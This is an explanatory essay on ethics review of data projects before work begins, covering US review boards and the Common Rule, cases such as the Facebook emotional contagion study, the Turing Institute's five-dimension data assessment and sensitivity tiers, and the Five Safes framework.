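# Ethics review of data science projects before work begins, and how it relates to data assessment and data protection law

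## Research ethics review and the data projects it misses

In an ethics review of a data project, people outside the project team assess, before work begins, whom the project could harm or wrong and what must change first. A data project can be any work that analyses data, or trains a model on them, to answer a question or build a tool. Some institutions pair the review with a data assessment, which checks whether the data are relevant, ready, reliable, safe to handle and plentiful enough for the task. Universities and hospitals have long had research ethics committees to review studies on people, but many data projects never reach one.

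One such project shows why ethics review differs from data assessment. In 2013 Danyllo and colleagues combined records from a financial institution with Twitter profiles from one region of Brazil. In the resulting network, people with similar access to credit clustered together socially and geographically, and the researchers noted that lenders could use such ties to judge whether an applicant was creditworthy. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, question the data, asking whether ties on Twitter resemble people's ties elsewhere or the correlation is spurious. They also question the project itself, asking whether Twitter users should now expect their social media activity to affect their chances of a loan.

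Better data could settle the first doubt but not the second, because an applicant could still lose a loan over a friend's debts even if the network predicted default very well. The second doubt is not clearly a reason to abandon the research, since, as Metcalf and Crawford point out, the same research could help someone track and reduce discrimination in lending. Somebody has to think this through, and a research ethics committee is the obvious candidate.

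### How committee review arose

Committee review grew out of medical abuses. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code required that every research subject give informed consent and be free to withdraw at any time, and the World Medical Association followed with the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Neither had the force of law in the United States. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 after a series of scandals, above all the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the disease progress in hundreds of Black men for forty years and withheld treatment. The Act created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

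The Belmont Report rests on three principles, which *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) explains for computer scientists. Respect for persons means acknowledging people's autonomy and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. Informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

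In 1991 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations based on these principles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until 2017, and researchers have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019. The rule works through institutional review boards (IRBs), as research ethics committees are called in the US.

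A board has considerable power over the projects that come to it. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no tie to the institution, and bars anyone with a conflicting interest from reviewing a project. The board can approve a project, require changes first, or reject it, in which case it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Federally supported research that needs a board's approval cannot start without it. Before approving a project, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. The requirement of equitable selection reflects the principle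 of justice, but it is much narrower than the question of who gains and who loses from the research.

Committees in other countries have a similar background. According to *Research Ethics Committees Processes*, a chapter in The Turing Way, a community-written handbook on data science, committees have historically focused on projects with human participants and so tend to put those participants' well-being first. The chapter is intended for the Alan Turing Institute's Data Study Groups, week-long events at which a team works on an outside organisation's data problem. It suggests that committees also ask applicants about the positive and negative consequences of their work for society. A committee can add that question unless a regulation prevents it, as the Common Rule does for American boards that apply it.

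### Why many data projects never reach a board

The Common Rule requires board review of a project only if it meets several conditions, and data projects tend to miss at least one.

The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that uses its own money to analyse its own customers. The work must also count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A model that a charity commissions to sort its own case files may not meet that definition, however many people it affects. The rule also excludes some activities from its definition of research, including journalism, public health surveillance and data analysis for criminal investigations.

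The project must then involve a human subject. HHS defines this as a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

A drug trial or an interview meets the first condition. A data project usually falls under the rule only if it meets the second, which requires information that is both private and identifiable. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay unpublished, as with a medical record. Public posts don't fit either description. Information is identifiable only if the investigator can readily ascertain whose it is, so a file stripped of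 names generally falls outside the rule. It is unclear whether the word "generates" extends the rule to a model that infers something intimate, such as sexual orientation, from public traces. The definition of private information depends on how people behaved or what they disclosed, and they never disclosed what the model inferred.

Boards also consider what a project studies. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) introduced Stanford University's separate Ethics and Society Review for AI grants in their paper *ESR*. They report that boards such as Stanford's count studies of human behaviour as human subjects research, but not studies of algorithms, and conclude that most AI research falls outside a board's remit.

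Projects that do involve human subjects may still be exempt. The federal regulations of 1974 contained no exemptions, as the National Academies show in a comparison of successive versions. The present rule has eight categories of exemption. The most important for data science is secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Such research is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it in a form that does not readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and does not re-identify them. Some other exemptions require a board to carry out a limited review, chiefly of privacy, but this one does not.

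Even when a project reaches a full board, the review is limited. The board must weigh risks against benefits, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". HHS gives effects on public policy as an example. There is a decent case for the restriction, since without it a board could block a study because its members disliked the probable findings. But the restriction also excludes societal risk, meaning possible harm to groups or to society rather than to the people studied. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish between risks to human subjects and risks to human society.

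If US federal money had paid for the Brazilian credit project, the bank's records would have counted as private information under these tests, but the Twitter profiles, if public, would not. If the researchers had matched named customers to accounts themselves, they would have been using identifiable private information, and a board might have had to review the project. If the bank had done the matching and given them a file without names or account handles, there would have been no human subject and no review, even though the people in the data, the finding and its use would have been the same. In either case, the board would not have weighed what happens when lenders start scoring applicants by their friends, because that looks very much like a long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

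### The assumption behind the gaps

Metcalf and Crawford trace the problem to an assumption throughout the American rules that the risk to people depends on what kind of data researchers obtain and how they obtain it. Under this assumption, what researchers do with the data afterwards hardly matters. That suits data science poorly, because its projects often aim to learn something new by joining datasets that reveal little on their own.

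Metcalf and Crawford's clearest example is New York's taxi records. In 2013 the city's Taxi & Limousine Commission released details of 173 million rides, after replacing the drivers' medallion numbers with scrambled codes. Outsiders quickly reversed the scrambling and could then see a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One data scientist combined the rides with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors, and someone else guessed which drivers were devout Muslims by looking at who stopped at prayer times. Metcalf and Crawford grant that proper scrambling might have made this much harder, so the problem was partly bad engineering.

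Metcalf and Crawford's other example is a 2016 study that used geographic profiling, a statistical technique from the investigation of serial crimes, to test whether a man whom a newspaper had named was the anonymous artist Banksy. The researchers took addresses for the man and his wife from electoral rolls and mapped the artworks against them. Their published ethical note said that they had used only data in the public domain out of respect for his privacy. They also said that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford could not see the board's decision, but think it probably approved the work because the data were public. If they are right, committees can stop such studies only if they treat the use of public data as something they can object to.

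Metcalf and Crawford criticized a 2015 draft of the revised Common Rule that would have excluded most research on public datasets from the rule. The final version exempts this research instead, but the practical difference is small because no board has to review research under that exemption. More usefully, the final version requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed as a question for policymakers whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers use their identifiable private information to develop AI.

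This doesn't mean that every data project should go through a medical-style board. Social scientists have complained for decades that rules for medical experiments obstruct harmless or valuable work. In one notorious case, a study had hospital staff follow a checklist of accepted practice when inserting catheters, which saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. The research team faced penalties for not getting consent from each patient and practitioner. Metcalf and Crawford, who recount this history, want more flexible review, still carried out by boards in universities. They think exempting a whole field is the wrong way to correct overreach.

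### The Facebook experiment

In 2014 Facebook staff and Jeff Hancock, then a social scientist at Cornell University, published a study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. Facebook had altered the emotional tone of the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, who did not know they were in an experiment. The study caused a public outcry when it was published.

The experiment was in substance human subjects research, since it fits the Common Rule's definition of an intervention, which includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes. The rule did not lead to independent review of the experiment because the work was split between Facebook, which carried out the intervention, and Cornell, which helped to analyse the results. Facebook, a private company, had no duty under the rule to seek review, and Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that it had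 used an independent process. Cornell had a review board, but according to Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, the board approved Hancock's role on the ground that Facebook's dataset already existed when he joined.

A review board might not have stopped the experiment. Today's rule exempts brief and harmless behavioural interventions only if the subject agrees in advance, so the experiment would have needed review. The board could then have waived consent if the risk was minimal, the waiver would not adversely affect users' rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. "Minimal" means no greater than the risks of ordinary daily life, and a slightly more negative news feed might well pass that test. The larger worry about the study is that a platform able to shift the mood of hundreds of thousands of people might use that ability. The board would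 have had to leave this worry aside because it concerns a long-range effect.

The legal scholar Michelle Meyer has defended experiments of this kind. She argues that critics suffer from an "A/B illusion", scrutinising the change that an experiment introduces but ignoring the existing practice, which is untested and may be worse. Facebook was already choosing what its users saw. Metcalf and Crawford accept that the old line between research and ordinary practice does not suit a company that experiments continually but, unlike Meyer, they conclude that such companies need enforceable standards of some other kind. Facebook responded to the outcry by setting up an internal review process for later experiments.

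AI papers often seem to report no ethics review, even when the research clearly involved human participants. McKee had a language model read every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). Roughly 9% of the papers reported collecting original data from people. About 26% of those reported an independent ethics review, with rates of 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI. Some reviews may have gone unreported, and the wide gap between the conferences is probably due in part to different reporting habits, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often review happens.

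### Responsible research and innovation

Another response to the gap is to leave the committee's remit alone and change how researchers plan their work, an approach known as responsible research and innovation (RRI). Its best-known version, set out by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), has four dimensions: anticipating the effects of research (anticipation), reflecting on its aims (reflexivity), involving those affected (inclusion) and changing course in response (responsiveness). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder that worked with all three, uses a version with four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

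The credit project's team might apply the steps as follows. It would anticipate by describing what could happen if lenders adopted the method, including unintended effects. EPSRC stresses that this means exploring possibilities, not predicting. The team would reflect by examining its own motives and assumptions, such as the assumption that a person's friends are a fair basis for a credit decision. It would engage by asking people outside the team, including borrowers, about these matters. It would act by letting the answers change the research, perhaps by turning the study into a search for discrimination in existing lending.

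An ethics board rules on a protocol before work starts and is mainly concerned with the people studied. AREA continues throughout a project and covers the purpose of the work and its effects on anyone, and the researchers do most of it themselves. But EPSRC does not wish to prescribe how they go about it, and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. It does say that RRI may be required in some areas and is part of the assessment of proposals, so a funding panel can give it some weight. However, AREA gives no outsider the power to refuse a project. A team following AREA should consider how the credit project would affect borrowers generally, which a board applying the Common Rule may not do, but the team can go ahead whatever it finds, whereas the board can refuse the project.

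Funders have also wavered over the term. The European Commission made RRI a theme across Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, but dropped it from that position in the next programme, Horizon Europe. The idea persists there in looser forms, such as the promotion of "open and responsible research", which the Commission lists among the things the programme supports. *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation* (2025), a working paper from the EU-funded REINFORCING project, adds "open" to the old name and recommends policies to revive the idea. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and Science Europe's *Advocacy on FP10* describes 2025 and 2026 as the years that will shape its successor's requirements.

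British funders have kept more of the vocabulary of responsible research and innovation (RRI). EPSRC updated its AREA page in January 2026. Its parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), prefers the shorter name "responsible innovation". UKRI's page *Responsible innovation*, updated in July 2026, refers researchers to AREA and describes the process as going beyond ethics, risk and regulation. UKRI's *Policy on the governance of good research practice* also lists ethical guidance and RRI as separate areas of policy. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation Guidance for IAA Applicants*, for 2025–26, describes RRI as an important component of awards from UKRI's Impact Acceleration Accounts. In its 2026 strategic framework for AI, UKRI uses the term "responsible AI" and promises the projects it funds appropriate tools and training, "mandated where appropriate".

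## What a data assessment measures

One doubt about the Brazilian credit project was whether ties on Twitter resemble people's ties elsewhere. A data assessment examines such doubts before work begins. *How to Data in Datathons* (Mougan, Bazzi and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for doing this. It is based on more than 80 projects from the Data Study Groups that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had run since 2016. The framework is for these week-long events, where a team that finds a problem with its data after starting has little time to address it.

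### Data Study Groups

A typical event has three or four "challenges", each a problem that a company, charity or public body brings with its data. A team of 8 to 12 people, mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, works on each challenge, and the teams do not compete. An experienced researcher guides each team as principal investigator, and a "challenge owner" provides subject knowledge. The team writes a report, which the principal investigator edits and institute staff review for rigour and clarity before publication.

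Manivannan's *Cracking Enigmas with Alan Turing Institute’s Data Study Group* describes an event in January 2025 at which one team had a year of ScotRail's unpublished data on train operations and passenger movements. In Manivannan's view, the aim was to develop an overall approach in the time available, not to find comprehensive answers.

The institute was still organising Data Study Groups in 2026, though they now take two weeks. The Alan Turing Institute's *Welcome to the September 2026 Data Study Group* describes a part-time week of online preparation followed by a full-time week in London. *Turing Data Study Group for PhD students and ECRs*, an announcement from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, describes the September challenge. CHIRP, a charity that lets maritime and aviation workers report safety concerns in confidence, had compiled a large dataset of maritime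 incident reports, and the team was to explore whether models could distinguish isolated incidents from broader safety trends. An earlier event, in January and February, was about the AI skills the UK labour market needs.

### From one scale to five

Grading data before a project is an older idea. In *Data Readiness Levels*, Lawrence (2017) argued that projects can overrun because nobody allows for the time needed to collect and clean data, and that people struggle to plan for a problem they have no words for. Lawrence proposed grading data in three bands, modelled on NASA's scale for how mature a technology is.

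Data start in band C, which is about access. The lowest level is "hearsay data", which somebody believes exist but nobody has checked. Data reach the top of the band once software can load them and somebody has dealt with the legal and ethical constraints on handling them. Band B is about whether the data faithfully record what people think they record, given missing values, entry errors and biased collection. Band A is about whether the data suit a particular task. The same customer records could be ready for predicting who will leave but not for predicting who will respond to a special offer.

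Lawrence offered anecdotes in place of quantitative evidence that the bands would help. In one, Lawrence planned to spend some spare weekend hours putting the records of 3,198 machine learning papers into a form that software could load. The records were all electronic and raised no privacy problems, but the job took about six working days.

Mougan and colleagues grade a dataset on five dimensions, rating each as insufficient, developing, functional or optimal. They grade the dimensions separately so that organisers can record that a dataset is clean but useless for the question.

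Appropriateness means how relevant the data are to the question. Data are rated insufficient if they are unrelated to it, such as weather records for a team predicting how consumers will respond to a new product. They are rated developing if they are related but lack what the team is trying to predict, such as past transactions without prices for a team predicting stock prices. Functional data are enough for the team to work with, though more data from the partner would help. Optimal data contain everything the team needs and are documented.

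Readiness measures whether the team can start analysing the data. At the insufficient level, nobody has collected any data or decided how to collect them. At the developing level, there are some data, or a clear method for collecting them, but their quality is uncertain. Public transport records from several sources that still need merging would be at the functional level. Optimal data are clean, complete and documented, and can go almost straight into a learning algorithm.

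Reliability concerns bias in the data. Data from a small, self-selected group are insufficient for a study of how a whole population votes. If organisers suspect a bias but cannot determine its source, the data are developing. If they know the bias and can correct for it or report it as a limitation, the data are functional, as in a survey of customers who chose to give feedback. Optimal data have no known bias that matters for the conclusions. The insufficient and functional examples both use self-selected groups, so the grade depends on what the team wants to conclude as well as on how the data were collected.

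Sufficiency concerns the quantity of data, judged against past events. Data are insufficient if similar amounts have held back similar projects, and optimal if there are more than at earlier successful events. A few recordings from a factory machine, too few to distinguish normal running from failure, would be rated "developing". Mougan and colleagues give no numerical thresholds because the amount needed varies with the problem and the method. That is reasonable, but it makes sufficiency hard to judge for an organiser with no past events to compare with.

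### Sensitivity tiers

The fifth dimension, sensitivity, is how private or confidential the data are. The scale measures how easily the institute can host an event with the data, so "optimal" means the least sensitive. Mougan and colleagues took the underlying categories from *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019), which defines five sensitivity tiers.

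| Tier | What the work involves | Level for a Data Study Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open information, with nothing personal or commercially sensitive | Optimal |
| 1 | Information that the team intends to publish, or could publish without harm to anyone's reputation, but keeps private for now | Optimal |
| 2 | Confidential information whose disclosure would do little damage, or data about people with their identities replaced by codes, if there is strong confidence in the disguise | Functional |
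| 3 | Personal data, including coded data with a weak disguise, or information that is commercially, legally or politically sensitive | Developing |
| 4 | Personal data whose disclosure would seriously threaten people's safety, health or security, or material likely to attract organised criminals or hostile states | Insufficient |

Each higher tier slows the work. The Alan Turing Institute runs Data Study Groups that use sensitive data in its Data Safe Haven, a secure computing environment. According to its *Sensitivity tiers*, users at Tier 2 cannot reach the internet from inside the environment or copy and paste to their own devices. At Tier 3 they can install only software packages from an agreed list, and must work on managed computers in rooms with controlled entry. Arenas and colleagues warn that too high a tier can lead to "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers who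 find the controls excessive copy the data to their own machines.

A Data Study Group cannot go ahead with a Tier 4 dataset, however good the dataset is on the other four dimensions. At Tier 3 the main outside threat is someone breaking into the environment, but at Tier 4 Arenas and colleagues also expect hostile actors to try to join the project team. Locked rooms and blocked internet connections offer much less protection against a team member, and each Data Study Group brings in a new team of outside researchers. The Alan Turing Institute has not built an environment for Tier 4 and tells staff in *Project classification* that it cannot support such projects.

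The boundary between Tiers 3 and 4 therefore matters, but Mougan and colleagues do not draw it clearly. Their example of Tier 3 data is a set of patient records with names, addresses and detailed medical histories, which they say "poses a substantial threat". Arenas and colleagues define Tier 4 in almost the same words.

A tier applies to a "work package", meaning the datasets together with what the team plans to do with them. Arenas and colleagues give the example of using public social media posts to identify people who may have an undiagnosed neurological condition. The resulting list of names is highly sensitive, so the work needs a higher tier than the posts alone would. If the team changes its analysis or adds another dataset, it has to classify the work again.

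This avoids much of the trouble that Metcalf and Crawford found in the American rules, where the risk depends on what kind of data researchers obtain and how. But the tier determines only how securely the team must work. A secure environment can keep the list of names from leaking, but the tier doesn't determine whether anyone should compile that list.

The project's lead researcher and a representative of the data provider must agree on the tier before analysis starts. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Classification process*, an independent referee must also agree for work at Tiers 2 and 3. If they cannot agree, Arenas and colleagues advise the lead researcher to reconsider the project, and to use the highest tier anyone proposed if it goes ahead. The institute's staff complete a separate data protection assessment.

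### Two scored projects

Mougan and colleagues applied the five dimensions to ten past challenges. One came from Cefas, a British government agency for marine science, whose research ship photographs millions of particles in seawater. More than 80 percent of the images show sand, seaweed fragments and other detritus, which staff pick out by eye before they classify the plankton. The challenge was to automate this work. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report* on the challenge describes a dataset of 58,791 images, about 17,000 of which show plankton.

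The April 2021 CityMaaS challenge was about making city travel accessible to people with disabilities. The team had to predict which places in a city were accessible and design a route planner for users with different needs.

| Dimension | Cefas plankton images | CityMaaS accessibility project |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Optimal: experts had already labelled the plankton by species | Developing: the data suited the prediction of accessible places, but for the route planner the team had only profiles of invented users |
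| Readiness | Functional: some images with the label "detritus" were empty | Functional: the team had to clean the data and make place names consistent |
| Reliability | Optimal: a single camera system on one ship took all the images, but Cefas did not think this a substantial risk | Developing: the data came from OpenStreetMap, where users' tags may be wrong, and 73% of places had the label "accessible" |
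| Sensitivity | Optimal: the data were open to anyone | Functional: the data were commercially sensitive |
| Sufficiency | Functional: some species had as few as 10 images and others as many as 4,000 | Developing: there were no data on routes |

The scores match the rough impression that descriptions of the two projects give, but the dimensions overlap. CityMaaS loses marks under both appropriateness and sufficiency because it had no suitable data for the route planner. Uneven categories lower Cefas's score for sufficiency and CityMaaS's score for reliability. Mougan and colleagues do not add up the scores, which is sensible because a total would count some faults twice.

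The Cefas work lasted beyond the event. Plankton Analytics' *Model-CEFAS-Pi-CopNonDetritus_42317.zip* (2022) contains a model the team developed there, along with faster versions for classifying images from the ship's camera. Mougan and colleagues credit the challenge's success to the close involvement of Cefas staff, so good data were probably not the only reason for it.

### What organisers do with a low score

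Tier 4 is the only score that rules a project out. Any score below functional prompts the organisers to talk to the challenge owner well before the event. Closer to the event, the principal investigator reviews the weak dimensions and considers, case by case, whether the project is still viable.

Sometimes the organisers can solve a problem by changing the question or who does a task. In a challenge from the University of Strathclyde, participants were going to run simulations during the event. The organisers asked the challenge owners to supply the simulations instead, so that participants could spend the week looking for patterns in them. In a project on air pollution in Bristol, the team found open data that allowed it to work at a lower sensitivity tier.

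Data assessments do not always catch problems in time. A University of Sheffield challenge on monitoring factory machines had recordings of normal operation and of failure, but not of the transition between them, which the team needed. Mougan and colleagues think they could have detected this if a principal investigator had been involved earlier.

The evidence for the framework is thin. The ten cases are the most recent of more than 80, and the organisers scored them themselves from the final reports. They acknowledge a publication bias, because the institute publishes only reports that meet its minimum standards, and some early reports may never have been published because of unresolved problems with sensitivity or mismatched expectations. Given this bias, it is unsurprising that none of the fifty scores is "insufficient". Ten are "developing", four of them for sufficiency. No project was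 above Tier 2.

The scoring was also retrospective. The Cefas team found the empty images while working with the data, so the readiness score reflects a problem that an assessment beforehand might have missed. The ten cases show that the five dimensions can describe what went wrong with a project's data, but not that scoring the data in advance leads to better projects.

### Newer tools

Much recent work on data readiness is about automating the checks. AIDRIN, the AI Data Readiness Inspector, is a toolkit that includes measures of fairness and privacy. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data from a physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the US, criticizes AIDRIN for applying many of its checks to the user's description of the data rather than to the data themselves. The assessment's own criteria include direct measurements, such as the number of records for each group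 of people. For privacy, they include k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. Measures like these could give people choosing a sensitivity tier a firmer basis than "strong" or "weak" confidence.

*SciHorizon-DataEVA* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents write new tests for each dataset, because fixed rules work poorly on data such as genomic sequences. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that checks a dataset's metadata (the information about the dataset) and recommends fixes before publication.

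Data assessment has become more automated, but there is still no common standard. Many tools score data against the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *AgentFAIR* (2026) notes that scores from different tools are not directly comparable, because the tools define the principles and combine the results differently. *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) lists characteristics that data providers should document, instead of giving a single verdict of "high quality", so that users can judge whether the data suit their purpose. For now, providers do their own assessments, and independent certification may come later.

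Mougan and colleagues leave ethics out of their five dimensions and treat it as a separate step. *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science* (2026) describes an evaluator that includes ethics in a dataset's overall score. An AI agent rates the dataset's metadata against a checklist and records its evidence, which experts can review, and a script turns the ratings into numbers. One of the score's four components is compliance with CARE, a set of principles on Indigenous peoples' rights over data about them. Because the agent works from metadata, this component can reflect only what somebody has written down about the dataset, which may include nothing about the project a team now wants to use it for.

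## Why ethics is assessed separately from the data

Mougan and colleagues did not include a sixth dimension for ethics in their framework because the Alan Turing Institute already assesses every Data Study Group challenge it hosts against guidance that David Leslie wrote for the institute in 2019. They treat ethics as "a separate step that is comparable in size to data assessment", but give no figures for its size. They also do not describe the step, because they think that ethics and data protection processes vary too much between countries, institutions and partners.

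That explains how one institute divides its work, but not why another should do the same. Readers have to reconstruct a fuller argument, with some help from writing about similar schemes. Four reasons seem plausible: ethics concerns the project rather than the dataset, good data must not make up for a serious wrong, the two assessments need different people, and they lead to different kinds of decision.

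### One dataset, two projects

In one of the ten challenges that Mougan and colleagues scored, the British Antarctic Survey supplied satellite images of two areas and the locations of more than 2,000 seals counted by hand. The team wanted to automate the mapping of seals and sea ice. The images were open and ready for a learning algorithm, so they scored "optimal" for both sensitivity and readiness. The project also seems unlikely to have wronged anyone.

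Public satellite images of inhabited land could score just as well. One team might use them to map crop disease and another to locate a refugee camp. If the camp's residents had fled an armed group, publishing the map could get them killed. But an aid agency might want the same map to decide where to send water. The images would be the same in all three projects, so inspecting them wouldn't show which project to allow.

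But data assessors already look at the project, which weakens this argument. The sensitivity tier depends partly on the planned work, so the camp map, for instance, would get a higher tier than the images. Assessors don't ask whether anyone should make the map, but organisers could easily add that question to the same form.

Some ethical faults do lie in the dataset. If somebody collected medical records without permission, every project that uses them has an ethical problem. So the argument shows that ethics reviewers must see the whole project plan, but not that they need a separate process.

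### Averages and vetoes

Suppose organisers added ethics as a sixth dimension and scored the four levels from 0 for insufficient to 3 for optimal. A project with perfect data and an appalling purpose would score 3 on each of the five data dimensions and 0 on ethics. Its average would be 2.5, halfway between functional and optimal. A harmless project that was functional on all six dimensions would average only 2, so anyone ranking projects by average would prefer the appalling one. Adding more data dimensions would raise the appalling project's average further, to 2.7 if there were nine.

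The scores don't have to be averaged, though, and Mougan and colleagues don't average them. Tier 4 already works as a veto, and organisers could add a second one for ethics.

A veto deals only with the worst level, though. Suppose the aid agency's project rates "developing" on ethics because the agency hasn't decided who else may see its map. If the organisers treated this like other low scores, they would decide case by case whether to go ahead, and they might well do so because the data is excellent and the event is close. They could instead require every serious ethical problem to be resolved first. But then ethics would work so differently from the other five dimensions that they would gain little by putting it in the same matrix.

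### Different people, different decisions

Checking a dataset requires knowledge of statistics and the subject, while judging the ethics of the camp map requires knowledge of refugees, armed groups and the law. Independence matters even more than expertise. The challenge owner and the principal investigator are well placed to judge the data, but they have reasons to want the project to happen. Being too generous about the data mostly wastes their own week, whereas the harm from being too generous about the ethics falls on people who had no say. The Alan Turing Institute's ethics policy (2025) lists objectivity and consistency among the aims of the institute's review process.

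The expertise is harder to divide than this suggests, because some decisions need more than one kind. Sorros's *DataKind UK Ethics Committee* describes the early work of the committee set up by DataKind UK, a charity whose volunteers do data science for other charities. One challenge was free text. It is fairly easy to remove most names, phone numbers and postcodes, but hard to be sure of removing them all, and even anonymous text can contain highly sensitive accounts of difficult topics. The committee decided not to ban free text, and wanted each decision to take account of the nature of the data, the subject matter, the potential benefit and the team's ability to remove personal data.

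Independence doesn't strictly require a separate step either. The Turing already has an independent referee for some decisions about sensitivity tiers, and an institution could put outsiders on a single panel that considered both the data and the ethics. Independence is still the best of the four reasons, because much of the value of an ethics review comes from having somebody outside the team who can refuse the project, and organisers who score their own events cannot provide that.

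The difference in outcomes is the weakest. Mougan and colleagues' assessment ends in grades, while an ethics review usually ends in approval, conditions or refusal, but people score ethics too. The UK Statistics Authority's *2021 Self assessment guidance V2.3* (2021) is for researchers who score their own work against a set of ethical principles, and the UK government's *Data Ethics Framework 2020* (2020) includes a scoring scale to help teams find which aspects of a project need more work. A data assessment can also end in refusal at Tier 4 or in a change of plan, as in the Strathclyde challenge. In both kinds of assessment a score can come before a decision, and who has the authority to make that decision matters more.

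### The case against a separate step

Bias is both a data fault and an ethical one. Mougan and colleagues list past social inequalities and underrepresented groups among the sources of bias under reliability. In the CityMaaS challenge, where most places had the label "accessible", a data assessor would see an imbalance that might lead a model to predict "accessible" too often. A wheelchair user who followed the model's advice might arrive at a flight of steps. Someone considering both the data and the ethics would realise that wrongly calling a place accessible is usually worse than wrongly calling it inaccessible, and could ask the team to adjust the model. If one group assesses the data and another the ethics, each may assume that the other has dealt with the bias.

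Medical researchers have had much the same dispute. UK policy on clinical research distinguished scientific review from ethical review. Dawson and Yentis (2007), in *Contesting the science/ethics distinction in the review of clinical research*, called the distinction incoherent and argued that ethics committees have an obligation to consider the science. There is good reason to agree, since a trial too badly designed to answer its question exposes patients to risk for nothing, which makes the bad design itself an ethical fault. Likewise, a council that assessed families with a model trained on too few cases would put them at risk for nothing. This is a reason for separate ethics reviewers to take on the extra work of considering the data, not a reason to abolish them.

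A separate ethics review may also let analysts treat ethics as someone else's job. After a panel has approved a project, analysts still decide which groups to merge, which errors to tolerate and where to set a threshold. The panel sees few of these choices, and an analyst who thinks of ethics as a form the team has already submitted may not notice that they matter ethically.

Finally, assessing ethics and data separately duplicates work. Both sets of assessors need to know where the data came from, whom they describe and how the team plans to use them, and data protection staff then ask for much the same information. The Alan Turing Institute's policy describes its ethics and data protection processes as working together, which should avoid some of the repetition.

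### The Five Safes

Many organisations that hold confidential data already assess ethics as part of the Five Safes, a framework with five dimensions: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The UK's Office for National Statistics devised it in 2003, initially with four dimensions, to plan a secure facility where academics could analyse its records. Ethics comes under safe projects, where the question is whether a use of data is "appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible", according to *The Five Safes*, a page on the framework's website. The framework has spread to statistics offices in Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway, and governments still build on it. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data*, from July 2026, the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in the UK, welcomed government guidance whose security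 measures follow the Five Safes approach.

A data holder can relax one kind of control if the others are strict enough. Ritchie and Green compare three common arrangements in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*.

| Arrangement | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data on the internet | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
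| Download under licence | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Secure research centre | High: staff review applications | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff check every output | Minimal: names and other direct identifiers removed |

Supporters of the Five Safes framework compare its controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, where one can be raised and another lowered. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) instead compares them to a house of cards. It argues that a dishonest researcher undermines most of the other controls, because researchers write their own project descriptions and can record the screen of a remote secure system. It also objects to assessing a project only once, at the start, because few projects follow their plans exactly.

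Ritchie and Green partly agree. They accept that the protections may depend on one another, and this is one reason they refuse to put numbers on them. They also think there is no meaningful measure of how "safe" a project is, and that any figures would rest on subjective choices about who might attack the data and how. So neither side thinks anyone could add up the five dimensions. Ritchie and Green conclude that people must judge the arrangement as a whole, while Culnane and colleagues conclude that the framework gives data holders false confidence.

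For ethics, it matters which of the Five Safes dimensions makes up for another. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, note that a project of great public interest can justify riskier choices on the other four dimensions. They point out that this makes no sense if the framework only measures risk, since a worthy purpose doesn't make a leak less likely. It does make sense as a judgement about what is appropriate, and ethics committees make similar judgements when they weigh benefits against risks. Using a secure room to justify a project that nobody should do would be much harder to defend. Yet Ritchie and Green allow a dimension to have no controls if the overall solution is appropriate.

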